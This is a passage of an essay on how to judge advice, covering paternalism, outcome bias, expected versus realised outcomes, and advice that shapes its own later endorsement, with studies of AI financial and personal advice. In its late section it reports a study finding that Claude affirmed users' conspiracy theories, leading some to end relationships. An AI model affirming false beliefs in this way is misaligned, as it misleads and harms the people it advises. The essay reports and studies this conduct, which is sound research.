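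The charge of paternalism is weakest for advisees like Luke and strongest for those like Thomas. Ruth is closer to Luke than she may look, because meeting other patients changed how she valued a year without her voice but not which treatment suited her.

Sugden and Sunstein also disagree about the word "paternalistic". If a GPS is paternalistic, Sugden says, then so are car mechanics, chefs and gardeners, and the word no longer means much. *Escaping Paternalism Book Club Part 5*, a blog post about a book by Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman, lists questions that may be more useful than the label, including whether the person invited the intervention, whether it is voluntary, and whether it comes from a competitor or a monopolist. A surgeon's opinion that Ruth asked for does well on all three if she can easily see another surgeon.

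### The replies and their limits

Outcome theorists can answer much of the charge of paternalism by letting advisees set the goals. An adviser to Ruth would ask how much her voice matters to her and use her answer. Anderson and colleagues take this approach in their proposal for a well-being mode, where users choose the model's role.

Judging advice by the advisee's own goals works less well when those goals are in doubt. After a divorce, a man tells his adviser that he wants only to be left alone. He may have discovered that he likes solitude, or he may be depressed. The adviser might help him lose his remaining friends by accepting the goal, or overrule a considered choice by rejecting it. Mill saw a similar difficulty with education, because people who have never had it may be poor judges of whether they need it.

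Dworkin thinks people would be most likely to consent to paternalism that preserves their ability to consider and carry out their own decisions. He would also put a heavy burden of proof on lawmakers who want to protect people from themselves, and require them to use the least restrictive means. An adviser could apply these rules too. She might suggest that the divorced man turn down invitations for a month rather than tell his friends never to call again. That serves his stated goal and keeps his options open, which Sugden also values. But this only works for someone who can wait, and Ruth can't postpone treatment until she is certain what she wants.

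Another reply is to let people choose whether to receive such advice. Odysseus ordered his men to tie him to the mast and ignore his later pleas, because he knew what the Sirens' song would do to him. Dworkin considers interference relatively easy to justify in this case, since Odysseus asked for it. Someone who asks an adviser to be tough with them has consented in a similar but milder way.

The people who would gain most from criticism may be the least likely to ask for it. A company could reach them by turning on a well-being mode by default, but many people would then be using it only because they had never opened the settings. Anderson and colleagues admit that even an optional mode is somewhat paternalistic, because defaults, labels and screen design still steer people. The mode also has no neutral name, since declining "well-being mode" sounds more foolish than declining "blunt mode".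 Anderson and colleagues want someone to audit these design choices. An audit could measure how strongly the choices steer people, but it couldn't determine how strongly they should.

Advisers can also explain why they disagree, as Anderson and colleagues would require of a model. If an adviser tells Ruth "you would live longer", she can reply that she knows and would rather sing, whereas "surgery is the better option" hides the value judgement. But disclosing an influence doesn't necessarily weaken it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a study of end-of-life care in which a default option affected people's choices just as much after they learned that someone had chosen it because it is usually effective. Advisers can also burden people by giving reasons too often, as with Ruth's diagrams.

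The most important protection against paternalism is that the advisee can say no. Sunstein, in *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, writes that people who reject a nudge may well have good reasons, since they may know best how to live their own lives. So a refusal is a decision to respect, and it can also be evidence that the adviser has missed something.

But a right to override advice can defeat the purpose of asking for it. On Sunday, a woman asks a chatbot to talk her out of contacting her former boyfriend. On Friday night, she tells it to stop arguing and help her write to him. Complying at once would make Sunday's request pointless, but refusing would hold her to an instruction she has withdrawn. Dworkin suggests waiting periods for some irreversible decisions. An adviser could do something much gentler: remind her of what she said on Sunday, ask whether she wants to sleep on it,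 and then respect her answer. This would sometimes fail to protect her, but the risk seems reasonable to accept so that the decision remains hers.

An outcome theorist might try to answer the whole objection by counting independence as one more outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if being respected as an independent agent is part of a person's good, then overruling people harms them, even when it also makes them healthier. But then the scorer must decide how much independence is worth. If it is worth one year of life, forcing Ruth to have surgery would still score higher, by 7 to 6, for anyone who counted only years. Followers of Kant would say that no number of extra years could justify forcing her. Outcome theorists can accept this too, if they use outcomes to judge which advice is best and treat the advisee's right to refuse as a fixed rule outside the score.

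### Evidence that would narrow the dispute

Researchers could find out how often the choice of weights matters by asking a few hundred patients like Ruth, before giving any advice, what a year without a voice would be worth to them. They would then score the same recommendations twice, once with each patient's own weights and once with the average weights. If only 5% of patients gave answers below 0.75, advisers using the average would recommend the wrong treatment to about 1 in 20. If 40% did, the charge of paternalism would be serious in practice.

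A similar study could show how many people resemble Thomas. Patients would see the operation described by its survival rate on one day and by its death rate on another, in random order, and then see both together. Advisers could follow the judgement of those who kept to one choice. If most people kept changing their minds, Sunstein would have to rely more on his direct inquiries into welfare, and advisers would have to be more open about the values behind their recommendations.

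Sunstein and Sugden also disagree about whether people want guidance for themselves or mainly for others. Sunstein cites evidence that strong majorities in several countries approve of nudges towards healthy living. Sugden replies that people may accept the minor inconvenience of being nudged so that their neighbours are nudged too, and that studies that varied whether the question referred to "people" or "you" have given conflicting results. Providers of a well-being mode could learn more from behaviour by randomly varying the mode's name and default setting, then recording who keeps it, who turns it off and what they were discussing at the time. If many people chose it under a plain name, kept it after it had disagreed with them, and chose it again months later, it would be hard to argue that the provider had imposed it on them.

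Tsai's complaint is harder to test with a survey because it concerns how advisers treat people, and he points out that someone can feel insulted without having been treated badly. Patients may also leave delighted with a charming doctor who condescended to them. Researchers would do better to record consultations and count how often advisers leave out an option, or reopen a decision after the patient has understood the facts and asked to move on.

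## How luck distorts outcomes, and what can be done about it

Suppose Ruth's doctor recommends radiotherapy based on Ruth's own values, and Ruth dies eight months later of a complication that affects one patient in 200. Radiotherapy was still the better choice by her values, given everything anyone knew at the time, but her children may decide that the doctor advised her badly.

Anyone who judges advice by its actual outcome credits or blames the adviser for luck. People do this even when they know the odds, and some do it while believing they shouldn't.

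### The same decision with two endings

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, reported five experiments on people's habit of judging decisions by their outcomes. In the first, 20 undergraduates rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite would be inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). The researchers reminded them to rate the thinking behind each decision.

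One case concerned a 55-year-old man whose chest pain had forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decided to go ahead. The students read two versions of this case, placed well apart in the list, one in which the operation succeeded and one in which the man died. They rated the decision 0.85 on average when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Across all seven matched pairs of cases, they rated the decision 0.70 points higher when it turned out well.

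Most of the students seem to have known that the result shouldn't affect their ratings. The researchers asked the last eight whether they should have taken it into account, and seven said no, though all seven had rated the successes higher. Four of the eight mistakenly said they had ignored the result.

The students' ratings could be defended, since a death on the operating table might be a sign that the physician had overlooked something. So Baron and Hershey also tested gambles settled by a fair roulette wheel, where there was nothing to overlook. A man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300, which is worth $240 on average. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated his decision to gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. If he took the safe $200, the result of the gamble he declined still affected their rating, which was 15.1 when the gamble would have lost and 9.3 when it would have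 won.

The fourth experiment is the closest to advice, because the patient couldn't decide and was ready to accept whatever the physician recommended. Other hospital staff performed the operation, so the physician's surgical skill didn't matter. Baron and Hershey excluded the ratings of students who thought results should count. The rest still rated the recommendation about 3 points higher, on the same 60-point scale, when the outcome was good. They also expected the luckier physician to be slightly more competent in future. These effects are small, but many students repeated answers they remembered giving earlier, which would have hidden some of the bias.

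Outcome bias can also lead people to choose the wrong adviser. In the fifth experiment, 111 students said how willing they were to let a classmate choose between decks of cards for them, with a red card winning $20. In one version, the classmate first drew from a deck with an unknown mix of colours, then switched to an ordinary deck. Switching makes sense after a black card, which suggests the unknown deck is short of red ones, but not after a red card. A classmate who switched after losing the first draw had decided better than one who switched after winning it. Yet among students who saw two wins, 13 became more willing to let the classmate decide and 1 became less willing. Among those who saw two losses, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

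Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case online with 692 people. Each person read only one ending, which is closer to real life, where we rarely see how the same decision would have turned out with different luck.

| Rating of the decision to operate, from −3 to 3 | Operation succeeded | Operation failed |
|---|---|---|
| 1988, physician decided | 0.85 | −0.05 |
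| 1988, patient decided | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 2023, physician decided | 1.81 | 0.45 |
| 2023, patient decided | 1.76 | 0.90 |

The bias was larger than in 1988, but the studies' designs differed, so the sizes are hard to compare. In both studies, a failure lowered people's judgments of the physician more than their judgments of a patient who had chosen for himself. If this holds generally, people are hardest on those who decide for someone else, and an adviser is in nearly the same position when the patient simply accepts the recommendation.

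The people in the newer study also disagreed with the seven students about whether the result should count when judging a decision. Their average answer was above 4 on a scale where 5 meant "definitely yes". Only 44 said that it shouldn't, and even they rated the decision 0.75 points higher after a success. Many people, then, don't think judging by results is a mistake, so we need an argument as well as an experiment to say that it is.

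### Advice that cannot be the best

The argument draws on a case from the philosopher Frank Jackson's *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection* (1991). Jill is a doctor whose patient, John, has an unpleasant but not dangerous skin complaint. She has three drugs. One will relieve the complaint without curing it. Of the other two, one will cure John completely and the other will kill him, but Jill cannot tell which is which.

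Jill should recommend the drug that brings relief, even though she knows one of the other drugs would have a better result. If we score relief at 80, a cure at 100 and death at −10,000, the safe drug has an expected outcome of 80, and picking one of the others at random has an expected outcome of −4,950. A reckless doctor who picks at random will still cure half of her patients. Anyone who looks only at those patients will think she advised them better than Jill would have.

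Some philosophers, often called objectivists, hold that what people ought to do depends on the facts, whether or not anybody knows them. They can point out that John is asking which drug will in fact do him the most good, not what Jill knows about the drugs. Judith Jarvis Thomson similarly wrote in her essay *Imposing Risks* (1986) that when people ask her for moral advice, she takes it to be her job to find out what is actually the case. If a pharmacist walks in, recognises the pills and points to the cure, John will feel that he now has the answer to his question, and that Jill's answer was only the best she could manage.

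The objectivist is right that advisers should aim for the best realised outcome, which is why they should investigate before recommending anything and why a better-informed adviser is worth paying for. But Jill can't pass on a fact she doesn't have. "Take whichever one cures you" would be true but useless. If she tried to name the drug that is in fact best, she could rule out only the safe one, so she would have to guess among the others and risk John's life. Once the pharmacist speaks, the odds change, and the cure also has the best expected outcome. Realised and expected outcomes favour different advice only while someone lacks information, and John consulted Jill because he lacked some.

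The philosopher Fred Feldman, who retells the case, doubts that expected outcomes help as much as they seem to. Critics of utilitarianism object that nobody can work out which action will have the best results, and many utilitarians reply that people need only consider expected results. Feldman argues that this reply fails. Jackson's case is easy partly because he tells us the options and the odds. Real advisers have to estimate the odds and may never think of the best option.

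The warning about expected outcomes is fair, but realised outcomes have a similar problem. To say that advice helped, we must compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. In *Consequentialism Cluelessness Clumsiness and Counterfactuals*, Hájek thinks that theories that judge actions by their actual consequences have highly dubious foundations. One remedy he considers is to use probabilities instead. There may be no fact about exactly how much Ana's bakery would have earned if she had opened it in March, but we can still say it would probably have failed.

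### How many clients it takes

We can reduce the effect of luck by looking at more than one result. Suppose many people in Ana's position consult adviser A or adviser B. B's advice is better by 35,500 on average, but if we compare one client of each, A's client ends up richer 30% of the time. With five clients each, A's group has the higher average about 19% of the time, and with ten each, about 9%.

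A researcher who wants firmer evidence can work out how many clients to follow. The answer depends on how widely the results vary compared with the difference between the advisers. In thousands, the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is about 73 for A's clients and 44 for B's. The number of clients needed for each adviser is

n = 7.84 × (73.3² + 43.5²) / 35.5² ≈ 45.2,

so 46 clients each would be enough. The 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of reporting one when there is none.

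Ana's advisers differ by an unusually large amount. Suppose instead that a careers adviser raises the share of clients who find a suitable job from 50% to 55%. That improvement is well worth having, but the same formula requires about 1,560 clients in each group. An adviser who took on two new clients a week would need 15 years to see that many.

Pooling results also works only if the clients' luck is independent. An investment adviser whose 500 clients all bought American shares before a good decade has had one piece of luck, not 500. Even a weak connection matters, because if any two clients' results have a correlation of 0.1, 46 clients provide only about as much evidence about their adviser as 8 independent ones would.

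### People who follow advice are different

A larger sample doesn't correct for differences between the people who follow advice and those who don't. In a hypothetical group of would-be bakers, half are well organised. Of these, 60% succeed, compared with 20% of the others. An adviser tells them all to paint their shop fronts blue, which has no effect on their success. If 80% of the organised bakers follow the advice and only 20% of the others do, then 52% of the followers succeed, compared with 28% of those who ignored it. Even with a million bakers, the blue paint would seem to raise the success rate by 24 percentage points.

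In the UK trial of personal advice from AI, people who followed advice about their hobbies improved as much as people who followed advice about their problems.

Random assignment removes this problem, as long as researchers compare everyone in each group, including those who ignored the advice. But including them makes a benefit harder to detect. If a quarter of the careers adviser's clients ignore the advice, the improvement for the whole group shrinks from 5 points to 3.75, and the researcher needs about 2,780 people in each group instead of 1,560.

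Assigning people to advisers at random also means that some will get the worse adviser, and most of us would rather choose our own doctor. Chatbot companies can assign users to different models more easily, but they would still have to wait to find out how those users fared, which could take forty years for a decision about a pension.

### Scoring the odds

Scoring the expected outcome directly is often quicker. Someone who knows that Ana has a 30% chance of finding enough customers can score A's advice at −12 and B's at 23.5 on the day she hears it, without needing a second client.

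The 30% estimate is the weak point, because adviser A could inflate it if allowed to supply it. If A put the chance at 90%, opening at once would have an expected outcome of 84 and testing a stall first would have 80.5, so A's advice to open at once would look better. The probabilities should therefore come from someone with no stake in the score, such as a researcher who has counted how many similar bakeries survive.

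This sort of scoring is well developed in finance. Baldinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Retail Investment*, studied US investors on a wealth management platform that added an assistant based on ChatGPT and Gemini in November 2024. Her PhD supervisor says in Gupta (2026), *Your Portfolio on AI*, that the data match whole conversations to the investors' later trades in all the accounts they had linked to the platform.

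Baldinger measured the investors' "return loss" rather than whether they got richer. Return loss is the expected return that people give up by holding too few different investments for the amount of risk they take. After they started using the assistant, the investors moved 7.6 percentage points towards index funds and away from individual stocks. Their return loss fell by 0.43 percentage points on average, and by 1.01 points among those with the least diversified portfolios. Taken as a yearly rate, the average reduction is worth $430 on a portfolio of $100,000.

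This improvement would probably not have shown up in realised gains. If investors' yearly returns have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, a researcher comparing two groups over one year would need about 34,000 people in each to detect a difference of 0.43 percentage points. Judging by realised gains would also have counted the advice as a failure for an investor who followed it and sold a technology share that kept soaring.

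Scoring expected returns corrects for luck but not for differences between people. Baldinger compared investors who began using the assistant at different times but weren't randomly assigned, so some may have turned to it because they had already decided to sort out their portfolios. Using return loss also means assuming that ordinary investors can't reliably pick winning shares. Most finance professors would accept that assumption, but an investor who could pick them would score badly for using that skill.

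Waiting for the results may not show who has skill, either. *AI Managed Household Portfolios* (Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan, 2026) collected stock recommendations from several AI models every day. The models favoured large companies that got a lot of media attention, and the resulting portfolios were undiversified. Their returns were not clearly better than those of comparable shares. The models may have had no skill, or a little that luck concealed. Either way, we can fault the portfolios for taking risks that broader ones would have avoided. Baldinger's investors, by contrast, moved towards index funds, which suggests that a model's advice depends a good deal on whether somebody asks it for stocks or for help with their savings.

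### The same luck for everyone

Choukhmane and colleagues controlled for luck in another way in their simulation of AI financial advice. They compared each simulated person who followed the advice with one who had exactly the same job losses, raises and market returns but saved and invested optimally, according to the standard economic theory of lifetime saving. Any difference between their outcomes must therefore come from their decisions.

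Comparing advisers under the same luck greatly reduces the number of cases needed. If we simulate Ana once with each adviser and give her the same customers both times, she ends up 10,000 better off with A than with B when there is demand and 55,000 worse off when there isn't. This difference varies much less than the results themselves, so by the same kind of calculation, about 6 simulated Anas would be as informative as 46 real clients for each adviser. This is only possible in a simulation, because a real client can't go through the same year with each adviser in turn.

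The comparison also revealed faults in the advice of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, a leading model at the time. People who followed it had over $1 million on average by age 65, and more than 99% of them held shares. But they spent too little of their savings in retirement, and when they lost a job, they cut their spending too sharply, even if they had money set aside for this. Measuring outcomes only by wealth would have missed these faults, because someone can die rich after decades of needless thrift.

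Some of these faults came from the questions ordinary people wrote. When the researchers used a prompt that set out the person's finances in full, stated the economic assumptions and asked for professional advice, the model's advice spread spending more evenly over people's lives. Poor information alone can lead an adviser to give poor advice, though a good adviser would have asked for the missing details.

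The main drawback of this method is that the theory may leave out something the advisee wants, such as leaving each of her daughters a house. Choukhmane told MIT Sloan that AI financial advice has no clear benchmarks, and that the models can't progress in the right direction until there is an accepted framework for how advice should vary between groups. The problem is worse outside finance, because researchers have a century of data on share prices but no comparable data on what happens to people who confront their mothers.

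### What the law does about hindsight

Courts and regulators have long had to deal with luck, because clients tend to complain after losing money. In the United States, brokers who recommend investments to ordinary customers must follow Regulation Best Interest, which the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2019. A broker must use reasonable care to understand an investment's risks, rewards and costs, and have good reason to believe it suits the particular customer. The Commission said it would assess compliance as of the time of the recommendation, "and not in hindsight".

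A broker who recommends a cheap, diversified fund a month before a crash has probably done nothing wrong, but one who puts a retired teacher's entire savings into a single biotechnology company has probably broken the rule, even if the shares triple.

Trustees have similar protection under the Uniform Prudent Investor Act of 1994, a model law that most US states have adopted. Courts applying it judge a trustee's decision by the circumstances when it was made. In malpractice cases, courts ask whether a doctor took reasonable care, since even excellent doctors have patients who die.

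These rules are close to the expected-outcome standard but less demanding, because they require only reasonable care, which a broker can meet with merely adequate advice. They also can't keep luck out entirely. The teacher whose biotechnology shares tripled has no loss to recover and little reason to sue, so her broker may go on to ruin another client. When a case does reach court, the judge and jury already know how the investment turned out, and Baron and Hershey's experiments with students suggest that instructing them to ignore the outcome won't be enough.

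Baron and Hershey propose reviewing a bad decision from the decision-maker's point of view at the time. Hiding the outcome from reviewers would help. A hospital could give outside doctors the patient's file as it stood on the day of the recommendation, mixed in with files from cases that went well, and ask what they would have advised. Regulators could inspect a random sample of brokers' recommendations instead of waiting for complaints, and so catch the lucky biotechnology broker.

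### When "bad luck" is an excuse

If we don't judge advice by its result, a bad adviser can blame bad luck for every failure. The adviser can tell a client who lost her savings that the odds were good, and she can't prove otherwise.

Baron and Hershey accept that results can be fair evidence when we don't know what the adviser knew, especially if the adviser has a motive to hide it. Suppose one doctor in ten recommends bypasses without checking whether patients are fit for surgery, and that 24% of these doctors' patients die, compared with 8% of other doctors' patients. If a patient dies and we know nothing else, the chance that the doctor was careless rises from 10% to 25%. That is a good reason to check the patient's records, but not enough to conclude that the doctor was careless. If the records show that the doctor made every check, the death no longer counts against the advice.

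Bad luck becomes a less plausible excuse the more often an adviser uses it. Suppose an adviser tells each of 20 clients that they have a 90% chance of success, and eight of them fail. If the 90% was right and the clients' outcomes were independent, eight or more failures would occur about once in 2,400 such groups. The adviser can plausibly blame bad luck for any one of those failures, but not for all eight. This check works only if advisers state their odds beforehand and somebody records them. A client could reasonably distrust an adviser who refuses to state them.

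An adviser might try to avoid blame by giving everyone gloomy odds, but if she tells 20 clients that they will probably fail and 15 succeed, her record will show that she was too pessimistic. If half of her clients succeed, she could instead tell every client that the chance is 50%, which is harder to fault. Those odds would be accurate on average but wouldn't help anyone decide whether to go ahead. An adviser who correctly tells some clients 80% and others 20% is better, and we can see this only by comparing each forecast with its result.

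If a friend gives you serious advice only once in ten years, her record is too short to judge her by, so you have to ask what she knew, what she assumed and whether she considered the alternatives. It is better to ask before you find out how things went, because afterwards you will have trouble judging her reasons as you would have at the time.

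## When advice shapes the endorsement it is judged by

The advisee is the natural person to ask, some years later, whether the advice was good. She knows how the decision turned out and has lived with it for longer than most researchers would follow her. If she says she is glad she took the advice, that seems to count heavily in its favour.

Advice may help to make a person glad she took it by changing what she values. Leila is 30 and lives near her sister in Leeds when a company in Oslo offers her a job. If an adviser persuades her to go, in ten years she will have Norwegian friends and prize her independence. If an adviser persuades her to stay, she will have helped to bring up her nieces and will think that nothing matters more than family. If she would be glad she took the advice in either case, her endorsement can't show which adviser advised her better.

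### How advice produces approval

The simplest way advice can shape its own endorsement is by giving the advisee false beliefs. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, Harman (2009) imagines someone who knows that an expedition will turn up misleading evidence of a great discovery. She can predict that she will come home convinced the trip was worth the expense, but that is no reason to go. Similarly, a man may be grateful for life to an adviser who wrongly persuaded him that his business partner was cheating him.

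Memory also tends to favour whatever people chose. In *Misremembrance of Options Past* (2000), Mara Mather, Eldar Shafir and Marcia Johnson had people choose between options that each had good and bad features. When tested later, people tended to credit the option they had chosen with more of the good features and the one they had rejected with more of the bad ones. Linda Henkel and Mather later misled some people about which option they had chosen, and their memories tended to favour the option they believed they had chosen. In Oslo, Leila may remember her old job as duller than it was.

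People's wants can also shrink to fit what they can still have. The philosopher Jon Elster called the results adaptive preferences, and his best-known example is the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Someone who follows advice to put all his savings into a pension he can't touch may decide that he never wanted to travel. Other people can't tell whether he is content because the advice was good or because he has made the best of a bad decision, and perhaps he can't either.

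Values can also change for reasons unrelated to coping. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul describes experiences, such as having a first child, that change what people value in ways they can't properly imagine beforehand. New parents who care less about their careers haven't necessarily made a mistake, but their values differ from those they had when they asked for advice. In *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, Harman (2015) replies that a woman could still decide rationally whether to have a child by relying on what parents tell her. She also considers the objection that this testimony is unreliable because parents will be thinking of how glad they are that their own children exist.

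### "I'll be glad I did it"

We often make decisions by predicting whether we will approve of them later. Harman had to choose one evening between working on a paper and seeing a film. She realised that if she worked, she would be glad the next day, and concluded that she should work. She uses "glad" to mean preferring what happened to what would have happened otherwise, which doesn't require feeling cheerful.

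Suppose a fourteen-year-old is thinking of having a baby and correctly predicts that she will love the child and be glad she had it. Few people would accept this as a good reason to conceive now, since her life would probably go much better if she waited. Yet she seems to be reasoning just as Harman did.

Both arguments appear to rely on a principle that Harman calls Reflection for Desires. It holds that you should prefer something now if you reasonably believe that you will later reasonably prefer it, and that you won't then be worse placed to know the facts or to judge what matters. A similar principle for beliefs is plausible. If you know that better evidence will convince you tomorrow that your roof leaks, you should believe it today.

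Harman argues that the principle fails for preferences. Beliefs always aim at the truth, which stays the same over time, but what we can reasonably prefer depends partly on whom we love, which can change. At 24, the young mother loves her nine-year-old son, so she can reasonably prefer a world with him in it, even while agreeing that it would have been wiser to wait. At 14, she has no such child to love, so she can't use her later preference as a reason not to wait.

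Measuring how glad people are doesn't solve the problem. In another of Harman's examples, Mary has four children and is barely making ends meet. A fifth would leave the whole family considerably worse off. She will be mildly glad if she stops at four, but if she has a fifth, she will love him so much that she can't bear to think of life without him. Anyone who judged advice by the strength of people's later approval would tell Mary to have the baby, because her love for him would make her approve of that choice more strongly than she would approve of having been prudent.

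Harman still thinks that "I'll be glad I did it" is usually a good reason. She would be glad she worked on the paper because working was the better choice, so her gladness is a sign of what she should do. Expecting to be glad stops being a good reason when she can see that the gladness would be unreasonable or would rest on misleading evidence, or when it would come from attachment to someone or from being unable to identify with the person she would otherwise have become.

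### "You'll be glad I did it"

Advisers, parents and doctors make a bolder prediction, because they use someone else's future approval to justify what they do now. Gerald Dworkin defended a version of this justification for parents, describing their paternalism as a wager that the child will later see they were right.

Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, tests the idea that later endorsement justifies an act against the story of an old clown from the Fratellini family. The clown said on French television that his father had broken his legs when he was a child so that he would walk comically, and he blessed his father for it. The father could perhaps have predicted this blessing, but it hardly justifies breaking his son's legs.

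John Rawls raised a similar worry about a psychiatrist whose treatment makes a patient give up one philosophical belief for another. Afterwards the patient endorses both the new belief and the treatment. The psychiatrist may be able to say only that the patient will be glad because the treatment will make her glad. Howard agrees that this answer justifies nothing, but thinks Rawls dismisses later approval too quickly. People also thank their parents for a love of music that piano lessons helped to cause, and every value we hold has some cause. It matters more whether the patient can now defend her belief with reasons of her own.

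Howard's remedy is to compare how the person would feel about each option. If the clown's father leaves his son's legs alone, the boy will probably be glad about that too, and nobody will have reason to suspect that he is just coping. If the father breaks them, he deliberately closes off most other careers, so he can't tell whether his son's later gladness is more than acceptance of what is left. The comparison favours leaving the boy alone. An adviser has an even stronger case if the advisee would be glad to have followed the advice and would regret not following it.

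Howard also separates endorsing a decision from being pleased with its results. If a father bets his daughter's college fund on slot machines and quadruples it, she can enjoy the money and still think he was reckless. Asking people only whether they are glad they took some advice misses this distinction, so a survey should also include a question about whether the advice was justified when they got it.

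Harman treats future gladness as evidence unless something undermines it, while Howard gives it no weight until we have compared the alternatives. Howard's rule seems safer for judging advisers, because an adviser who wants good reviews gains by recommending whatever people become attached to, whereas people deciding how to spend an evening have little reason to fool themselves.

### When either choice would please

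Their main shared example is a hearing mother who must decide whether her deaf baby should have a cochlear implant, a device that gives some access to sound. The child would probably grow up glad of either choice, because it would shape his friendships and his sense of who he is. Harman thinks the mother should choose the implant, on the controversial assumption that it is worse to be deaf than to hear. Howard rejects that assumption but agrees that the child's future gladness can't settle the choice.

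Leila's choice is similar, though she is an adult and can make it herself. If she moved to Oslo, she would be glad largely because of people she hasn't met yet and because she could no longer picture herself as the aunt who stayed. By Harman's tests, that gladness is therefore a poor reason to go, and the gladness she would feel in Leeds is an equally poor reason to stay. Howard's comparison also favours neither choice, since she would be glad of either and regret neither.

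Even if Leila would be glad of either choice, both philosophers deny it follows that she can't go wrong. The fourteen-year-old, for example, might be glad either way and still have a much worse life if she conceived now. Leila's adviser should go back to questions whose answers don't depend on which future Leila is asked, such as whether the job is secure, how often she could afford to fly home, and how much it would matter to her, as she is now, to miss her nieces' childhood.

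Howard's comparison can also go wrong when the adviser influences both paths. Suppose a recruiter recommends Oslo and, after Leila declines, spends years sending her photographs of fjords and the salaries of people who accepted. She may well come to regret staying. The recruiter could then say that she would have been glad to go and was sorry that she didn't, but the recruiter would have partly caused that regret.

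According to *Will I Regret This?* (2026), some doctors refuse younger women's requests for sterilisation because they predict the women will regret it, although we lack a clear understanding of how regret affects well-being. A woman whose doctor refuses her at 27 might have a child at 33 and be overjoyed. By Harman's reasoning, her joy wouldn't show that the doctor was right, because it would come from loving that child. Predicted regret may still deserve some weight when patients consider it themselves. Howard argues in *Transformative Choices and the Specter of Regret* that doing so can be both rational and true to oneself.

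### Giving each self a share of the decision

If Leila today and Leila in ten years would judge differently, perhaps both should have a say. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew came to this idea after spending a long time trying to decide whether to adopt a child. His current values might favour staying child-free, while the values he would have as a parent might favour adopting. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018) proposes that such a person should act like a group whose members are their past, present and future selves. Each self scores the life in question, and the person chooses the life with the highest weighted average score.

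Here is a simple version for Leila, who longed to live abroad when she was 20.

| | Go to Oslo | Stay in Leeds |
|---|---|---|
| Leila at 20 | 70 | 30 |
| Leila now, at 30 | 40 | 60 |
| Leila at 40, living the life she chose | 90 | 80 |
| Average with weights of 10%, 60% and 30% | 58 | 63 |
| Average with weights of 10%, 30% and 60% | 73 | 69 |

Leila should stay if her present self counts most and go if her future self does. The table omits what she would think, after choosing, of the option she rejected. This fits the argument in *Prudence for changing selves* (Bykvist, 2006) that how you would have felt about a life you never led is irrelevant to what is prudent.

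This method makes the choice of weights explicit. Anyone who asks for Leila's endorsement only at 40 makes the same choice without stating it, by giving that self a weight of 100%. But somebody has to set the weights, and Leila can't work them out from her scores. She also has to assume that a 90 from one self means as much as a 90 from another.

A weighted score can also favor manipulation. Suppose a cult could make Leila at 40 rate her life at 100, while her two earlier selves each rate it at 30. With the second set of weights, joining the cult scores 72, which is higher than the score for staying in Leeds. We could give less weight to a self that the cult created, but doing that fairly requires already knowing which changes of values are acceptable.

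The same difficulty affects nudges that are supposed to leave people "better off, as judged by themselves". *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) discusses Paul and Sunstein's concern that if a nudge changes people's values, they may approve of it afterwards only because of that change. Informed endorsement has this problem too, since an ideal adviser who speaks for Leila has to start from either her earlier or her later self.

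### People who acted on what a chatbot told them

*Who's in Charge?*, a study by researchers from Anthropic and other institutions, looks for such effects in 1.5 million real conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The study counts a conversation as disempowering if it led someone to hold less accurate beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values.

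The researchers could seldom tell from a transcript what a person valued, so they mostly measured the potential for these harms. That potential exists when a man has Claude write every message to his girlfriend, even if each message says exactly what he feels. One Claude model removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the potential for harm in the rest from "none" to "severe". More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of people's ratings. The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as expressions of regret.

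| | Severe potential | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | none found |
| Distorted actions | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

The last column includes conversations with moderate and severe potential. Anthropic reports that mild potential was much more common, appearing in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each kind. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those on software development.

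Some users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then said the words weren't really theirs and that they should have trusted their intuition. Others adopted conspiracy theories that Claude had affirmed, and some of them ended relationships or confronted the supposed conspirators. Most of these people went on believing the theories and expressed no regret.

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations, users gave low ratings to those that had apparently distorted their actions or value judgements. This is weaker evidence than it seems that people turn against bad advice once they have acted on it, because the comparison is partly circular. The researchers often recognised these distortions by the user's regret, and users who regret what they did can be expected to give lower ratings. The researchers might not have counted someone who sent a message Claude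 wrote and was happy with it, or someone who regretted sending it but never came back to say so. We therefore can't tell from the study what share of people come to regret following Claude's advice.

The ratings from people with distorted beliefs are more informative because the researchers could identify such beliefs without relying on signs of regret. These users still gave above-average ratings. A developer who asked them again a month later might well get the same answer, since people don't always give up false beliefs with time.

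These people asked Claude what to do or whether they were in the wrong, and it told them, usually without pushing them into anything. Some may have had a settled wish to let someone else decide, and would say so on reflection. We can't tell from their ratings alone whether they had that wish or a habit they would rather not have.

### Showing people how they use AI

One way to find out is to show people the habit. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) recruited 52 people in the United States who regularly used ChatGPT or Claude for personal matters. Participants uploaded their chat histories, which contained 140,834 messages and went back as far as December 2022. An AI model then separated personal questions that asked for a judgement, a decision or a ready-made message from those that asked for help in reaching one. For example, "Was my manager unfair to criticize me?" asks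 for a judgement, while "What might make that criticism fair or unfair?" asks for help in reaching one.

Participants first said how they thought they used AI, then saw charts of how they had actually used it, with examples from their own messages. Only 12 of the 52 had correctly named their most frequent kind of personal request, and they tended to underestimate how often they asked to be told what to think or do.

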